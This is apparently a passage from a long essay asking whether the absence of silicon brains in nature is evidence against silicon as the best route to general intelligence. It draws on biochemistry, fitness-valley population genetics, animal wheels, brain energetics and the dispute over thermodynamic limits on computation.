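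Evidence that microbes do any of this in the wild is weaker still. Zhang and colleagues reported signs of it in a filter full of bacteria that was breaking down a siloxane. They then left the siloxane in dilute acid for 30 days without any bacteria, got what appeared to be the same main product, and withdrew the claim. *Are Si–C bonds formed in the environment and/or in technical microbiological systems?* describes this episode and casts doubt on the identification of another product. Petkowski and colleagues nevertheless expect a few natural compounds with silicon-carbon bonds to be discovered. They base this on a comparison with boron, which is also hard to separate from oxygen. Chemists have reported one compound from cranberries in which boron bonds with carbon, so a plant can apparently overcome this difficulty when the product is useful enough.

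Long molecules, rather than crystals, are perhaps the most promising chemistry for a biological silicon circuit. Chemists have made chains of up to 500 silicon atoms, and such chains can conduct electrons. With suitable side groups, some of the shorter ones dissolve in water and form tiny bubbles similar to cell membranes. A cell that could make these chains might have silicon wires without needing to melt silicon in a furnace. It would first have to remove the oxygen from the silicon, which takes about 440 kilojoules per mole of silicon, and nobody has found an enzyme that does this.

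### Bacterial wires and crystals

Organisms that conduct electricity use carbon compounds and metals. Cable bacteria live in seabed mud as filaments of thousands of cells, up to several centimetres long. Cells deep in the mud take electrons from sulfide, and cells near the surface pass them to oxygen. Fibres running the length of the filament carry the current between the two groups of cells. In 2019, Filip Meysman and colleagues measured conductivities above 20 siemens per centimetre in these fibres, which is high for living material, although copper reaches about 600,000. *Geobacter*, another mud bacterium, grows much shorter filaments in which electrons pass along a row of haem groups to iron minerals outside the cell.

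Other microbes grow crystals of electronic materials. Some yeasts and bacteria lock up toxic cadmium in particles of the semiconductor cadmium sulfide that are only a few nanometres across. Magnetotactic bacteria, which steer by the Earth's magnetic field, make crystals of the iron oxide magnetite. Each crystal grows in its own membrane pocket, usually to between 35 and 120 nanometres, and the cell lines the crystals up in a chain. Such control over the size and position of crystals would be valuable for manufacturing circuits. The ingredients of all these materials are common, or at least stable, in water, but elemental silicon is not.

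None of them is a switch that can amplify a signal. In a computer, a small signal has to control a larger one that is strong enough to operate several more switches. Otherwise the signal fades after a few steps. The nearest thing to a biological transistor may be a device that Robin Bonné and colleagues built in 2020, in which a cable-bacterium filament carried the current. A voltage on a separate electrode changed how well the filament conducted. But the researchers supplied the electrodes, and electrons moved through the filament about 10,000 times less readily than they do through crystalline silicon. In nature, no known bacterial wire controls the current in another. A filament joins the two ends of a chain of cells, while a computer would need a power supply and millions of insulated connections between particular switches.

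Organisms can make fine patterns, glass pure enough to guide light, conducting fibres and small semiconductor crystals. No organism is known to make elemental silicon, let alone purify it, dope it in a controlled way or protect it from water. Nothing in physics rules these steps out, and life has had four billion years, so the probability that living things could make silicon electronics is above zero. But a high probability is hard to defend, because several essential steps have no known biological counterpart. Even an illustrative probability of 5% would keep r too low for the absence of silicon brains to be strong evidence against silicon as the best route to general intelligence.

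### Why nerves use ions

The evolutionary optimality challenge's condition about other means complicates this. If bacteria can conduct electrons over centimetres, animals might have evolved electronic nerves without any silicon. Their nerves instead use ions, which are charged atoms or molecules. When a neuron fires, sodium ions rush in through channels in its membrane, changing the voltage across it and opening the next channels along the fibre. Potassium ions then flow out and restore the original voltage. A sceptic could argue that electronic signalling was available to evolution and must have been worse than ionic signalling.

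The fibres in cable bacteria conduct electricity more than a thousand times better than the salty fluid inside a nerve fibre, so poor conductivity is not the explanation.

History probably explains much of why nervous systems use ions. All cells control the ions that cross their membranes, partly to avoid swelling or shrinking, and many single-celled organisms already use ions for signalling. *Paramecium* reverses when it bumps into something because calcium ions flow into the cell. Choanoflagellates, the closest single-celled relatives of animals, have genes for voltage-sensitive sodium channels like the ones in nerves. There is strong evidence that these parts are older than nervous systems, so the first animals with nerves already had ionic parts available. This doesn't settle whether electronic parts would have worked better.

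Ion channels also amplify signals, which a bacterial wire does not. A small change in voltage opens a channel, and millions of ions a second can then pass through it, driven by a concentration difference that the cell has already built up. The pulse gets fresh energy all along the fibre, so it arrives as strong as it started. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out the essentials of this mechanism in 1952 from experiments on squid, and it is among the best established in biology. It explains well why a plain conducting fibre could not simply replace a nerve, but it does not rule out an undiscovered biological switch for electrons.

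An electronic nerve would also need some way to turn its current into the chemical effects that calcium produces in animals. When a signal reaches the end of a nerve fibre, calcium ions enter and trigger the release of chemicals onto the next cell. In a muscle, calcium sets off the contraction. Biologists know the role of calcium in detail, but the idea that it kept animals from evolving electronic nerves is an inference. Electrons can also change proteins directly, so a converter may not have been especially hard to evolve.

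A weaker suggestion is that electronic nerves would be dangerous. Stray electrons do react with oxygen to form compounds that damage cells, but animals already move huge numbers of electrons through the proteins of their mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy, and keep the damage within limits.

No animals have electronic nerves that biologists could compare with ionic ones, so nobody can tell how much each of these explanations contributes. To the extent that history is responsible, animals have ionic nerves because of what their early ancestors had to work with, and this is little evidence of how well electronic nerves would have served them.

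## Whether selection could have reached silicon by small steps

Even if cells could strip the oxygen from silica, purify the silicon and keep water away from it, a lineage would have had to acquire these abilities one inherited change at a time. An engineer can spend ten years on a machine that does nothing useful until it is finished, but selection cannot favor a change because it will be useful later. *Assessing constraints on the path of regulatory sequence evolution* gives the generally accepted rule that each step in adaptive evolution must improve the organism's fitness, or at least not reduce it.

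### Hills and valleys

Biologists often picture evolution by small steps as movement across a landscape. Each point stands for a possible genetic make-up, neighbouring points differ by one mutation, and height stands for fitness. A population moves uphill because the individuals a little higher up leave more descendants. A review of Richard Dawkins's book *Climbing Mount Improbable* in the London Review of Books compares the process to a game in which you take a step at random, carry on if someone calls "warmer", and go back if someone calls "colder".

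A population that follows this rule reaches the top of the hill it started on, even if that hill is low. That top is a local optimum, because any single step from it leads down. The dip between it and a higher hill is a fitness valley, and individuals that start to cross it leave fewer descendants than those that stay at the top.

Brains made of neurons are on one hill in this picture. If silicon is the best route to general intelligence, silicon brains may be on a higher hill, but its height doesn't affect whether selection could reach it by small steps.

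The picture misleads in a way that favours the sceptic. A walker on a hill can go in only a few directions, but a genome with millions of sites can change in millions of ways. An apparent summit may therefore have a ridge leading off it in a direction the picture leaves out. Nobody has mapped the landscape between neurons and silicon, and Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009) acknowledge in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* that biologists know very little about which landscapes are typical in nature.

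### Waiting for several mutations

Imagine a population of a billion organisms in which any particular site in the genome mutates once in a billion births. An adaptation that needs one specific mutation will turn up in about one generation. If it needs k specific mutations, and all of them have to happen in the same birth, the expected wait in generations is

wait = 1 / (N × μᵏ)

where N is the size of the population and μ is the mutation rate. That makes a billion generations for two mutations and 10¹⁸ for three. Bacteria that divided every hour would have had only about 3.5 × 10¹³ generations in four billion years.

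But the mutations rarely have to happen together. An organism can often carry the first one for many generations before one of its descendants gets the second, and Weissman and colleagues worked out how much this helps. Suppose the first mutation makes no difference to fitness. Most families that carry it die out within a few generations by chance. About one family in T lasts T generations and grows to about T members, which gives it roughly T × T births in which the second mutation could occur. A family that reaches 31,600 members therefore has about a billion such births, and will probably produce the double mutant. This population gets about one new single mutant per generation, and about one in 31,600 of them founds a family that large, so the wait falls to tens of thousands of generations.

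A harmful first mutation is a bigger obstacle. If it reduces fitness by 1%, the families that carry it hardly ever grow beyond about 100 members, so they have few chances to get the second mutation. The table uses the formulas of Weissman and colleagues to estimate rough waiting times, in generations, for a combination of mutations so useful that it nearly always spreads once it appears.

| Mutations needed | All in one birth | Neutral intermediates | Intermediates 1% less fit |
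|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 billion | tens of thousands | 10 million |
| 3 | 10¹⁸ | several million | 10¹⁴ |

In the last column, each extra mutation multiplies the wait by ten million. But if every step is useful on its own, the population only has to wait for one mutation at a time.

A specific pair of mutations takes longer to arise in a small population. In *Waiting for two mutations*, Durrett and Schmidt (2008) estimated the wait for a pair that switches off one site where a protein attaches to DNA and creates another. They found that a few million years are enough in fruit flies, but that humans would need more than 100 million. This is because the effective population size, a measure of how many individuals contribute to later generations, is about 10,000 for humans and 2.5 million for the flies. Large animals with large brains therefore have difficulty crossing fitness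 valleys.

Durrett and Schmidt also corrected a well-known misuse of the first formula. Michael Behe, a biochemist who argues for intelligent design, started from the pair of mutations that makes malaria parasites resistant to the drug chloroquine. He calculated that such a pair would have had about a 1% chance of appearing even once in all mammals in 200 million years. Durrett and Schmidt put the wait at 31.6 million generations in a single species with a million copies of each gene, because a neutral first step makes the wait 31,600 times shorter. The same correction applies to the argument that evolution could never have reached silicon because too many things had to go right at once. These waits are for mutations specified in advance, and they would be shorter if many different combinations worked.

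Populations may have other ways to cross a valley. Cells sometimes make mistakes when building proteins, so an organism with only the first of two mutations may produce a few protein molecules that have both changes. If those molecules are useful, selection can favour the first mutation before the second appears in any organism's DNA. *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* (2007) describes this mechanism and stresses that it involves no foresight. *Game changing mutation* presents a model of sexual reproduction in which a single mutation can be enough to cross a valley.

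All of these results concern a handful of changes to genes that already work. A silicon circuit would need new enzymes, filters, insulation and wiring, which probably means hundreds of mutations or more. A population could accumulate that many only if most of them were useful, or at least harmless, when they arose.

### What a half-built transistor would be for

Eyes evolved by useful steps. A patch of light-sensitive cells helps an animal tell where the sun is. If the patch sinks into a pit, the animal can better sense the light's direction. A pit with a narrow opening works like a pinhole camera, and adding a lens sharpens the image. According to Live Science's *Why Don't Any Animals Have Wheels?*, biologists have estimated that the whole sequence could take as little as 400,000 years. In his 1991 Royal Institution lectures, *Growing up in the universe*, Dawkins compared this kind of evolution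 to reaching a summit by a long, gradual path around the mountain.

In the essay *Common Pathways of Illumination*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould points out that Darwin's account of the eye started from nerves that were already sensitive to light. Gould writes that biologists cannot simply say that "eyes are so good; therefore natural selection can fashion them." P1 relies on the same inference about silicon. For silicon, the equivalent starting point would be a cell that already made a little elemental silicon for some other purpose.

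The most plausible use for a speck of silicon is as a light sensor or an extra source of energy. Silicon absorbs light, and a junction between two differently doped regions turns that light into an electric current, as in a solar cell. But organisms already had proteins for sensing light and chlorophyll for capturing its energy, both made from ordinary carbon compounds. Selection would have favored the speck only if its added benefit outweighed the energy needed to make it, around eight molecules of ATP for every silicon atom.

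The same kind of junction lets current through more easily in one direction than the other. This would only help a cell that has electron currents to direct. Cable bacteria do, and the junction might conceivably stop electrons from flowing back when conditions in the mud changed. Adding a third connection would turn the junction into a transistor, which could strengthen a weak signal from a sensor. The organism could benefit from this without a whole computer, just as the first animals with nerves benefited from them without a whole brain. This route is speculative, and each step would require the cell to have already solved the chemical problems of the previous one.

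Engineers also reached transistors through intermediate steps that were useful in themselves. Radio operators used semiconductor crystals to detect signals long before the first transistor in 1947, and manufacturers made purer silicon for radar during the Second World War. But these steps were useful because of radio and radar, neither of which would have helped a worm leave more offspring.

Failing to think of a path is weak evidence that there isn't one. People used to ask what use half an eye could be, and biologists found good answers. However, P1 requires a path to have been very likely, and nobody who defends it seems to have described the steps.

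### Why animals have no wheels

Wheels are a good test of the reasoning behind P1. They are simpler than eyes and very useful to people, yet no animal travels on them. Some animals curl up and roll, but the whole body turns rather than a separate wheel.

Gould asked in *Kingdoms Without Wheels* (1981) how blood, nutrients and nerve impulses could cross the gap between an axle and a living wheel, since any vessel or nerve joining them would twist as the wheel turned. Science Musings (1993) calls this objection too pessimistic, because electric motors pass current to spinning parts and chemical reactors have seals that let fluids into turning shafts. Some clams and snails have a freely turning rod in the stomach, which tiny hairs rotate to wind in strings of mucus. The rod is a secretion and needs no blood supply. An animal could perhaps grow a wheel similarly from dead material such as horn,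 although it would still have to turn the wheel and replace it when it wore out.

Dawkins put more weight on the lack of useful intermediate stages. Live Science quotes a 1996 article in which he suggested that the wheel may be "unattainable in evolution" because it lies on the far side of a deep valley. A partly evolved wheel that could not yet turn would not help an animal move.

The anatomist Michael LaBarbera doubted that animals would gain much from wheels. A wheel pushed from behind cannot climb a step as high as its axle, and wheels sink in mud. University of Houston's *A Man with Wheels?* retells Gould's example of people giving up wheels. Chariots ranged over North Africa and the Middle East for 2,000 years, but camels replaced wheeled transport after the Romans left. One boy could manage six camels, while a cart needed a driver and several thirsty oxen. Wheeled transport did not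 fully return until engines could power it.

To explain why animals lack wheels, Gould argues that they could not make them, Dawkins that they could not reach them by small steps, and LaBarbera that wheels would not have raised fitness. Biologists can disagree about which reason matters most and still agree that the lack of wheeled animals is no argument against trains. Wheels are the best way to travel only where there are roads and rails, as a sceptic might point out. But this means that the best design depends on the surroundings, and a data centre is at least as far from an animal's natural surroundings as a railway is.

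Evolution can produce a machine that seems useless until it is complete, if the parts had earlier uses. The bacterial flagellum may be an example. Many bacteria swim by turning this corkscrew-shaped tail with a rotary motor in the cell membrane, driven by a flow of protons. The tail is so small that it needs no blood vessels or nerves. The motor is related to a syringe-like device that some bacteria use to inject toxins into other cells, so many of its parts may have been useful before anything rotated.

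This helps the sceptic somewhat, since transistors can be microscopic too and bacteria live in enormous populations. But the flagellum is made of proteins, which every cell can already make. A bacterium can modify a protein by changing a few letters of DNA and using the same machinery as before, whereas a bacterium with no elemental silicon has no silicon parts to modify.

### Tinkering and the dispute over adaptation

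The biologist François Jacob described this dependence on existing parts in *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977). He compared evolution to a tinkerer, who makes something that works out of whatever is lying around, rather than an engineer, who works from a plan with materials and tools chosen for the job. His examples include the lung, which developed from part of a fish's gullet, and the human brain, whose newer parts sit on top of much older ones like a jet engine on a horse cart. In this sense, the abundance of silicon in the ground did not make it available to animals, because selection had to work with the parts they already had.

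Two years later, in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) criticised colleagues for having too much faith in selection as an optimising agent. They objected to the habit of dividing an organism into separate traits and inventing a benefit for each. On their view, an organism is an integrated whole, and its ancestry, development and basic body plan limit what selection can do with it. The title refers to the tapering triangular spaces beneath the domes of St Mark's in Venice. Gould explains in *The Pattern of Life's History* that these spaces are left over when a dome rests on arches, although mosaics fill them so well that they seem designed for the purpose. In the same conversation, he compares a population under the strictest form of Darwinism to a billiard ball that goes wherever selection pushes it. P1 has to assume that selection has something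 like this freedom, because it treats a design's absence as evidence about its quality.

Many biologists rejected the criticism. Queller (1995) calls the paper a polemic and a rhetorical masterpiece, and says that John Maynard Smith, Ernst Mayr and George Williams had dealt with its arguments effectively. Maynard Smith answered that optimality models do not assume perfect organisms. A biologist lists an animal's options, works out which would be best, and compares it with what the animal does. If they differ, the biologist looks for a missing constraint or a mistaken guess about the benefits.

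This is a good defence of the method, and an eye is hard to explain without a great deal of selection. But the defence doesn't support P1. A model of how crabs choose mussels compares large mussels with small ones because those are what the crab can find. Similarly, a silicon brain was an option for an animal only if its ancestors could have grown one, so even a committed adaptationist has to settle that question first.

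### How ionic nerves became locked in

Animals have had ionic nerves for more than 500 million years. Any silicon rival that appeared after them would have had to compete from its first crude version, even if a perfected silicon brain could beat a perfected ionic one. The first silicon switch would probably have been slow, leaky and wasteful of energy, and it would have been competing with neurons that selection had refined for millions of generations.

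The transistor began with a narrow use. Hearing aids were among its first commercial products in the early 1950s, because their wearers would pay extra for a device that was smaller and used less battery power than one with vacuum tubes. Many computers kept using tubes for years. For silicon to start the same way in biology, there would have to be a job that neurons do badly and a single poor silicon switch does well. It is hard to name such a job.

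Where faster nerves were useful, evolution modified existing ones. Squid have some very thick nerve fibres, which carry pulses faster than thin ones, and vertebrates wrap many of theirs in a fatty insulator called myelin. A mutation that replaced the basic mechanism of nerves would risk disturbing the heartbeat, breathing and movement all at once. Biologists call such multiple effects pleiotropy, and *Assessing constraints on the path of regulatory sequence evolution* describes it as a major constraint on evolutionary paths. But Bostrom and colleagues note that, over long periods, evolution usually gets around harmful side effects, for instance through other genes that counteract them. An accidental duplicate of a gene can also change while the original keeps working.

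Lock-in does not explain everything. Sponges have no nervous system for silicon to displace, and some already make glass fibres that guide light, yet in hundreds of millions of years they have not evolved silicon circuits. The chemistry is a better explanation for this, or perhaps an animal fixed to the seabed would have little use for a computer.

There are no data for calculating the probability that small steps could have led to silicon, even assuming that cells could have made the parts. A probability of 50% seems generous when nobody can describe the steps. Multiplying it by the illustrative 5% for the chemistry would limit r to 2.5%, and any doubt about whether a silicon brain would have raised its owner's fitness would lower that limit.

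### Whether humans are evolution's route to silicon

One objection to P2, the premise that evolution did not exploit silicon computation, is that evolution did exploit it by producing humans, who make chips. The University of Houston piece makes the same point about wheels: "Nature has bred the one animal clever enough to invent the wheel."

Biologists count some objects outside the body as products of natural selection. Beavers with different genes may build slightly different dams, for example, and the better dams help their builders leave more offspring. Processors, by contrast, have improved enormously since the 1970s while the genes of their designers have hardly changed. Engineers learn from each other and from written records, and OUPblog describes this build-up of cultural information as a kind of evolution that has produced tools unknown to biology. Natural selection gave humans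 hands, language and the ability to plan, but it did not select them for making transistors.

So the objection depends on what "evolution" covers. If it covers everything that evolved creatures make, P2 is false and C1 no longer follows. That would not prove that silicon is the best route to general intelligence, because humans also make chips for other purposes, and many things they make work badly. If "evolution" means only the natural selection of inherited differences, P2 is true, but P1 then has to be true in the same narrow sense. The sceptic cannot defend P1 by saying that evolution in the broad sense eventually finds everything worthwhile, and then defend P2 by excluding what humans make.

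So far the objection is mostly about a word, but it is more interesting as an explanation of how silicon computers could arise when the early steps toward them were useless. People can pay for a furnace or a purification plant years before it produces anything useful, because they can imagine the result. If only creatures that plan can build silicon computers, some other kind of intelligence has to come first, however good silicon turns out to be. We would then expect carbon brains to appear but no silicon brains, and the first chips to arrive only after a species had become good at making tools. The history of life fits that expectation, but it would look the same if silicon were a poor material for thought, so the long absence of silicon brains does little to distinguish the two possibilities.

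A sceptic can fairly answer that humans have so far shown only that silicon computes, while P2 is about silicon that thinks. Only the record of actual machines can settle this. A sceptic can also reply that people still have to build and maintain the hardware, as OUPblog points out, but this is a weaker objection because a human brain also depends on other organs to feed it and cannot copy itself.

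## What selection rewards and what brains are good at

If some animal had grown a working silicon circuit, the circuit would have become common only if its owners left more descendants than their relatives, and better thinkers do not always do that. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, notes in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that every living species has three billion years of unbroken reproduction behind it. Bacteria have reproduced for that long without neurons.

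### What a brain costs its owner

Intelligence can bring an animal food, safety or mates, but social animals often have easier ways to get them. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* suggests that people may do better by being likeable and relying on someone else's cleverness than by solving problems themselves, and that some biases that help in a group make reasoning less accurate. This is plausible but hard to test. The essay also notes that social skill and general intelligence tend to go together, so selection for social skill may also have made people cleverer.

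An adult's brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the calories the body burns at rest, and in newborns the share is 65%, according to Douglas Fox's 2011 *Scientific American* article "The Limits of Intelligence". At 20 watts, an adult brain needs about 410 kilocalories a day, even during a famine.

A brain also has to build itself from a single fertilised cell, and its cells have to replace their worn-out molecules while they work. The head has to fit through the mother's birth canal, which cannot easily widen in an animal that walks on two legs. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick add in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* that a bigger brain would need a stronger neck and more protection against knocks, which already injure the brains of boxers. A chip that shared the skull with neurons, or replaced them, would have had to meet the same demands.

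### Neurons and transistors compared

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and hardware, compares brains with chips at length in *Brain Efficiency*. Most of the figures in this table are Cannell's or are derived from Cannell's. The sizes are from Fox's article.

| | Neurons | Silicon | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | about 1,000 pulses a second | about 1 billion cycles a second | Partly: far more of a brain works at once |
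| Signal velocity | up to 100 m/s | about half the speed of light | Yes |
| Energy | about 10⁻¹³ J per synaptic operation | about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J per transistor switch | No: a synapse does much more than a switch |
| Memory | about 5 bits per synapse | 1 bit per simple cell, with any number of cells | Partly: a synapse also computes |
| Smallest reliable part | fibre 150–200 nm wide | 22 nm transistor (2011) | Partly: a fibre is a wire, not a switch |
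| Repair | by the cell itself, constantly | by replacing the part | Yes |
| Copying what it has learnt | not possible | exact | Yes |

The energy figure for synapses comes from dividing the brain's power, which Cannell takes to be 10 watts, among some 200 trillion synapses that each operate about once every two seconds. A synapse roughly multiplies two numbers when it adjusts an incoming signal by its own strength. A chip has to switch a great many transistors to do the same, so a single transistor's seeming 2,000-fold advantage in efficiency overstates the chip's advantage. Cannell makes a fairer comparison between a whole brain and a graphics processor from 2021. He estimates that they perform a similar number of multiplications per second, the brain on about 10 watts and the processor on about 300.

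Even this comparison assumes that a synaptic operation is worth about as much as a multiplication on a chip. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a 2023 post about a contest to check Cannell's claims, objects that the two are different kinds of quantity. A chip's rating measures how many calculations it can finish in a second, and nobody can convert a number of synaptic operations into a similar measure. The ratio between brains and chips therefore depends on the task. A person may need several minutes to multiply two long decimals, so almost any chip beats the brain by an enormous factor at that task, but they are much closer at recognising pictures.

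The need to move data also reduces silicon's millionfold advantage in speed. A brain stores each connection's strength at the synapse where it is used, while a conventional chip has to fetch it from memory. Cannell calculates that reading all the connections of a brain-sized network once, from memory 3 centimetres away, would use almost 3 kilojoules, so reading them 100 times a second would require about 300 kilowatts. One 2021 graphics processor could do the arithmetic for such a network at the brain's speed, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. About 1,000 processors could hold the network and run 1,000 copies of it, each at roughly human speed.

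Cannell thinks brains are slow because slowness saves energy. With a fixed power supply, a designer can build a large memory that works slowly or a small one that works fast, and an animal that learns over decades needs a large one. This is a good reason for an animal to have slow neurons, but a weaker reason for a company to build slow computers.

### The least energy that erasing a bit can take

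Physics sets a minimum on the heat that some computations release. Rolf Landauer calculated this minimum for erasing a bit, which means resetting a memory cell to 0 regardless of what it held before.

Before the erasure, the cell could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible microscopic arrangements to fall, so the number of arrangements in the surroundings must at least double. Physicists measure this number by its logarithm, the entropy. Doubling it adds k ln 2 to the entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T adds Q/T. Therefore

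Q ≥ kT ln 2

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the right-hand side is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The brain uses 10⁻¹³ joules per synaptic operation, more than 30 million times the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit. That would be extremely wasteful if a synaptic operation only had to erase one bit. How wasteful it is depends on what the operation has to involve, and researchers disagree about that.

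### The dispute over brain efficiency

Cannell concludes that the brain uses at most about ten times the minimum energy possible for a computer of its size. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous blogger DaemonicSigil replies that thermodynamics does not require most of the energy use included in this calculation.

Cannell and DaemonicSigil disagree first about reliability. Heat can knock a switch into the wrong state, with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy holding the switch in place. If E is only kT ln 2, the switch is wrong half of the time. Cannell therefore allows up to 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) for a reliable bit, about 50 times the Landauer limit. DaemonicSigil agrees that holding a reliable bit takes that much energy, but points out that only kT ln 2 has to become heat when the bit is erased, and a computer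 could in principle recover the rest.

A second disagreement is about multiplication. Synapses compute with many ions, whose random movements add noise to the result. Cannell estimates that a synapse needs about 100,000 ions to match the precision of an 8-bit number, which takes roughly 6,000 electronvolts of energy. DaemonicSigil replies that physics does not require multiplying this way. A digital device that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards them has to erase at most 16 bits, which takes about 0.32 electronvolts. But that minimum is very hard to approach, because a real multiplier produces many intermediate results and would have to avoid erasing those as well.

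These assumptions lead to very different totals. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, Cannell's figure for multiplication comes to about 0.1 watts, and he estimates that wiring adds as much as 1 watt, so by his account a brain that runs on 10 watts is efficient. DaemonicSigil's figure comes to five millionths of a watt, not counting wiring, which would put the brain two million times above the minimum.

Wiring caused the longest argument. Cannell pictures a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each using roughly the minimum energy to pass a bit to the next. This predicts that a wire loses 10 to 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³ joules) per bit per millimetre, about what real wires on chips lose. But moving a bit is not the same as erasing it. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a full hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy.

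The physicist Steven Byrnes objects to the tiles themselves. On a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole length, so the parts of the wire never hold different bits and there is nothing to erase. Another participant, spxtr, tested the limit on a thick coaxial cable 100 metres long. With 1 watt going in, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and could in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. It therefore loses less than 0.1 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, over a hundred times below Cannell's lowest figure. Such a cable couldn't fit inside a chip, but a law of physics would have to apply to thick cables too.

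Cannell helped fund the prizes for the best criticisms. The organiser, a self-described layman, had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view but became much more sceptical, and called the tile model "likely invalid" in the award post. That is one person's judgement, but the cable and the hard drive are strong counterexamples.

Cannell's main defence is that his claim was always about conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat. He accepts that exotic machines could eventually do better, and that he should state this restriction more often. Brains may therefore be close to the best that conventional switches and wires allow and still use a million times more energy than physics requires. The remaining disagreement is about engineering. DaemonicSigil thinks superconducting wires, which have no electrical resistance, are realistic if someone is willing to cool the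 computer, while Cannell thinks they will be impractical for the foreseeable future.

The physicists David Wolpert and Jess Riedel, both consulted by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, also emphasised different things. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert takes the brain's massive energy use as a reason to presume that evolution has made it very efficient. Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain comes near Landauer's limit, and *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) mentions biological signals that use billions of molecules to convey about 5 bits. These views are compatible because selection probably removed a lot of waste from brains but could only choose among brains that cells could build.

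Cannell's conclusions offer little support to a sceptic about silicon. He thinks that what researchers lack is knowledge of how the brain works. He estimates that with it they could train a brain-sized model on about 1,000 graphics processors within a month for about $1 million, and run it on a kilowatt or less per mind. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes considers Cannell wrong about wires but doubts that the dispute directly matters to the risks from AI.

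### Limits of brains made from neurons

Cochrane and colleagues ask how much more intelligent a brain could become if it went on using neurons. They treat intelligence as how fast a brain can compare what is happening now with everything it remembers. A bigger brain has more memories, but its signals have further to travel. Thickening the fibres helps only a little, because a fibre has to be four times as thick to carry signals twice as fast, and the extra bulk pushes everything further apart.

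The number of connections per neuron involves a similar tradeoff. With 10,000 each, a signal can reach any part of the brain in about four steps, and Cochrane and colleagues put the total response time at 20 milliseconds. With only two each, the brain could be little more than a centimetre across, but a signal would need 50 steps and about 100 milliseconds. If every synapse had a direct line to every other, one step would be enough, but the brain would be 100 metres wide and take 10 seconds to respond. (Their formula for volume actually gives a width of more than 400 metres.)

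Blood vessels also take up space. They fill about a fourteenth of the brain, and that fraction doubles whenever the brain's diameter doubles, so after three doublings they would fill more than half of it. Cochrane and colleagues conclude that the best possible brain of this type would have about twice the volume of ours and perform only 20 to 30% better. The precision of this estimate is doubtful, because they give the brain's power as 50 watts, more than twice the usual figure, and repeat the myth that people use less than 10% of their mental capacity. But the diminishing returns do not depend on those mistakes.

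Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but they would be too noisy. The channels that let ions into a nerve fibre are so small that heat can open them by accident. Stiffer channels would misfire less but take more energy to open. Neurons instead use easily triggered channels and rely on large numbers of them to average out the errors, but a very thin fibre has too few channels for this. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that fibres become "impossibly noisy" at a width of 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest fibres in the brain probably already send about six false pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100.

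Fox also reports evidence that evolution has explored neural designs thoroughly. Honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains, but the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth finds the same basic arrangement in their circuits for vision, smell and navigation. When distant lineages arrive at similar solutions, there may be little room left for improvement. A sceptic can fairly take this as a sign that neurons are well organised, but all these animals have neurons, so the similarity shows at most what works best with neurons. Cochrane and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion to P1. They suggest that the next step in evolution may be to adopt silicon, because neurons are near their limit and silicon was still improving.

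### Kelly and Hoel on tradeoffs

Kelly argues against superhuman AI without relying on claims about neurons. He denies that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more of. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but its other abilities are weak. Kelly thinks human thinking is also specialised, for the survival of one species. He applies the engineering maxim "You cannot optimize every dimension" to minds, and expects a machine that does everything to do worse than specialists at each task. He also questions the assumption that the limit of intelligence is far above us, since humans might already be at the maximum.

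The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed this into a general "no free lunch" principle, which holds that getting better at one thing makes a mind worse at something else. No organism could be the fittest in every environment, and Hoel thinks a superintelligence is impossible for the same reason. The name comes from theorems Wolpert helped prove, which show that no search method beats any other on average across all possible problems. But that average includes problems with no pattern to learn, and a mind can be poor at those without any practical disadvantage.

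*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* accepts that no mind can be best at everything, but argues that a machine would not need to be. Humans use much of their mental capacity for things an AI could do without, such as running a body and keeping up with rivals in a group, so a designer could trade much of that capacity for other abilities. The essay also notes that human mental abilities tend to rise and fall together, the opposite of what Hoel's principle would suggest. Although no single species is fittest everywhere, human civilisation has come close enough to take over almost any habitat people want.

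This reply works well against limits that come from metabolism or childbirth, but it does not remove every tradeoff. Noise, energy and memory constrain chips too, and a fixed power supply still forces a tradeoff between the speed of a computer's memory and its size. The reply shows only that the limits for machines may lie somewhere else, and we can't infer where from the human brain. Kelly would accept part of this. He thinks only tissue like ours can think just as we do in real time, but he expects silicon minds to think differently and sees that as their main advantage.

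### Whether a chip would have paid its way

An animal whose brain ran on 2021 hardware would have starved. If the brain's 20 watts are a fifth of what a resting body uses, the body uses about 100 watts. Replacing the brain with Cannell's kilowatt of processors would raise that to 1,080 watts, and the animal would need about eleven times as much food.

Evolved silicon would not have to resemble a graphics processor, however. Cannell estimates that a silicon computer built like a brain, and working at a brain's pace, would use about the same 10 watts that he assumes for the brain. Running it 1,000 times faster would take 10 kilowatts. If that is right, an animal would have gained little by switching, because it could not have supplied the power for the speed that makes silicon attractive. If DaemonicSigil is right about the physics, a perfected device could have done the same work with much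 less energy, saving up to a fifth of the food that a resting person needs, which would have been a large advantage in a famine.

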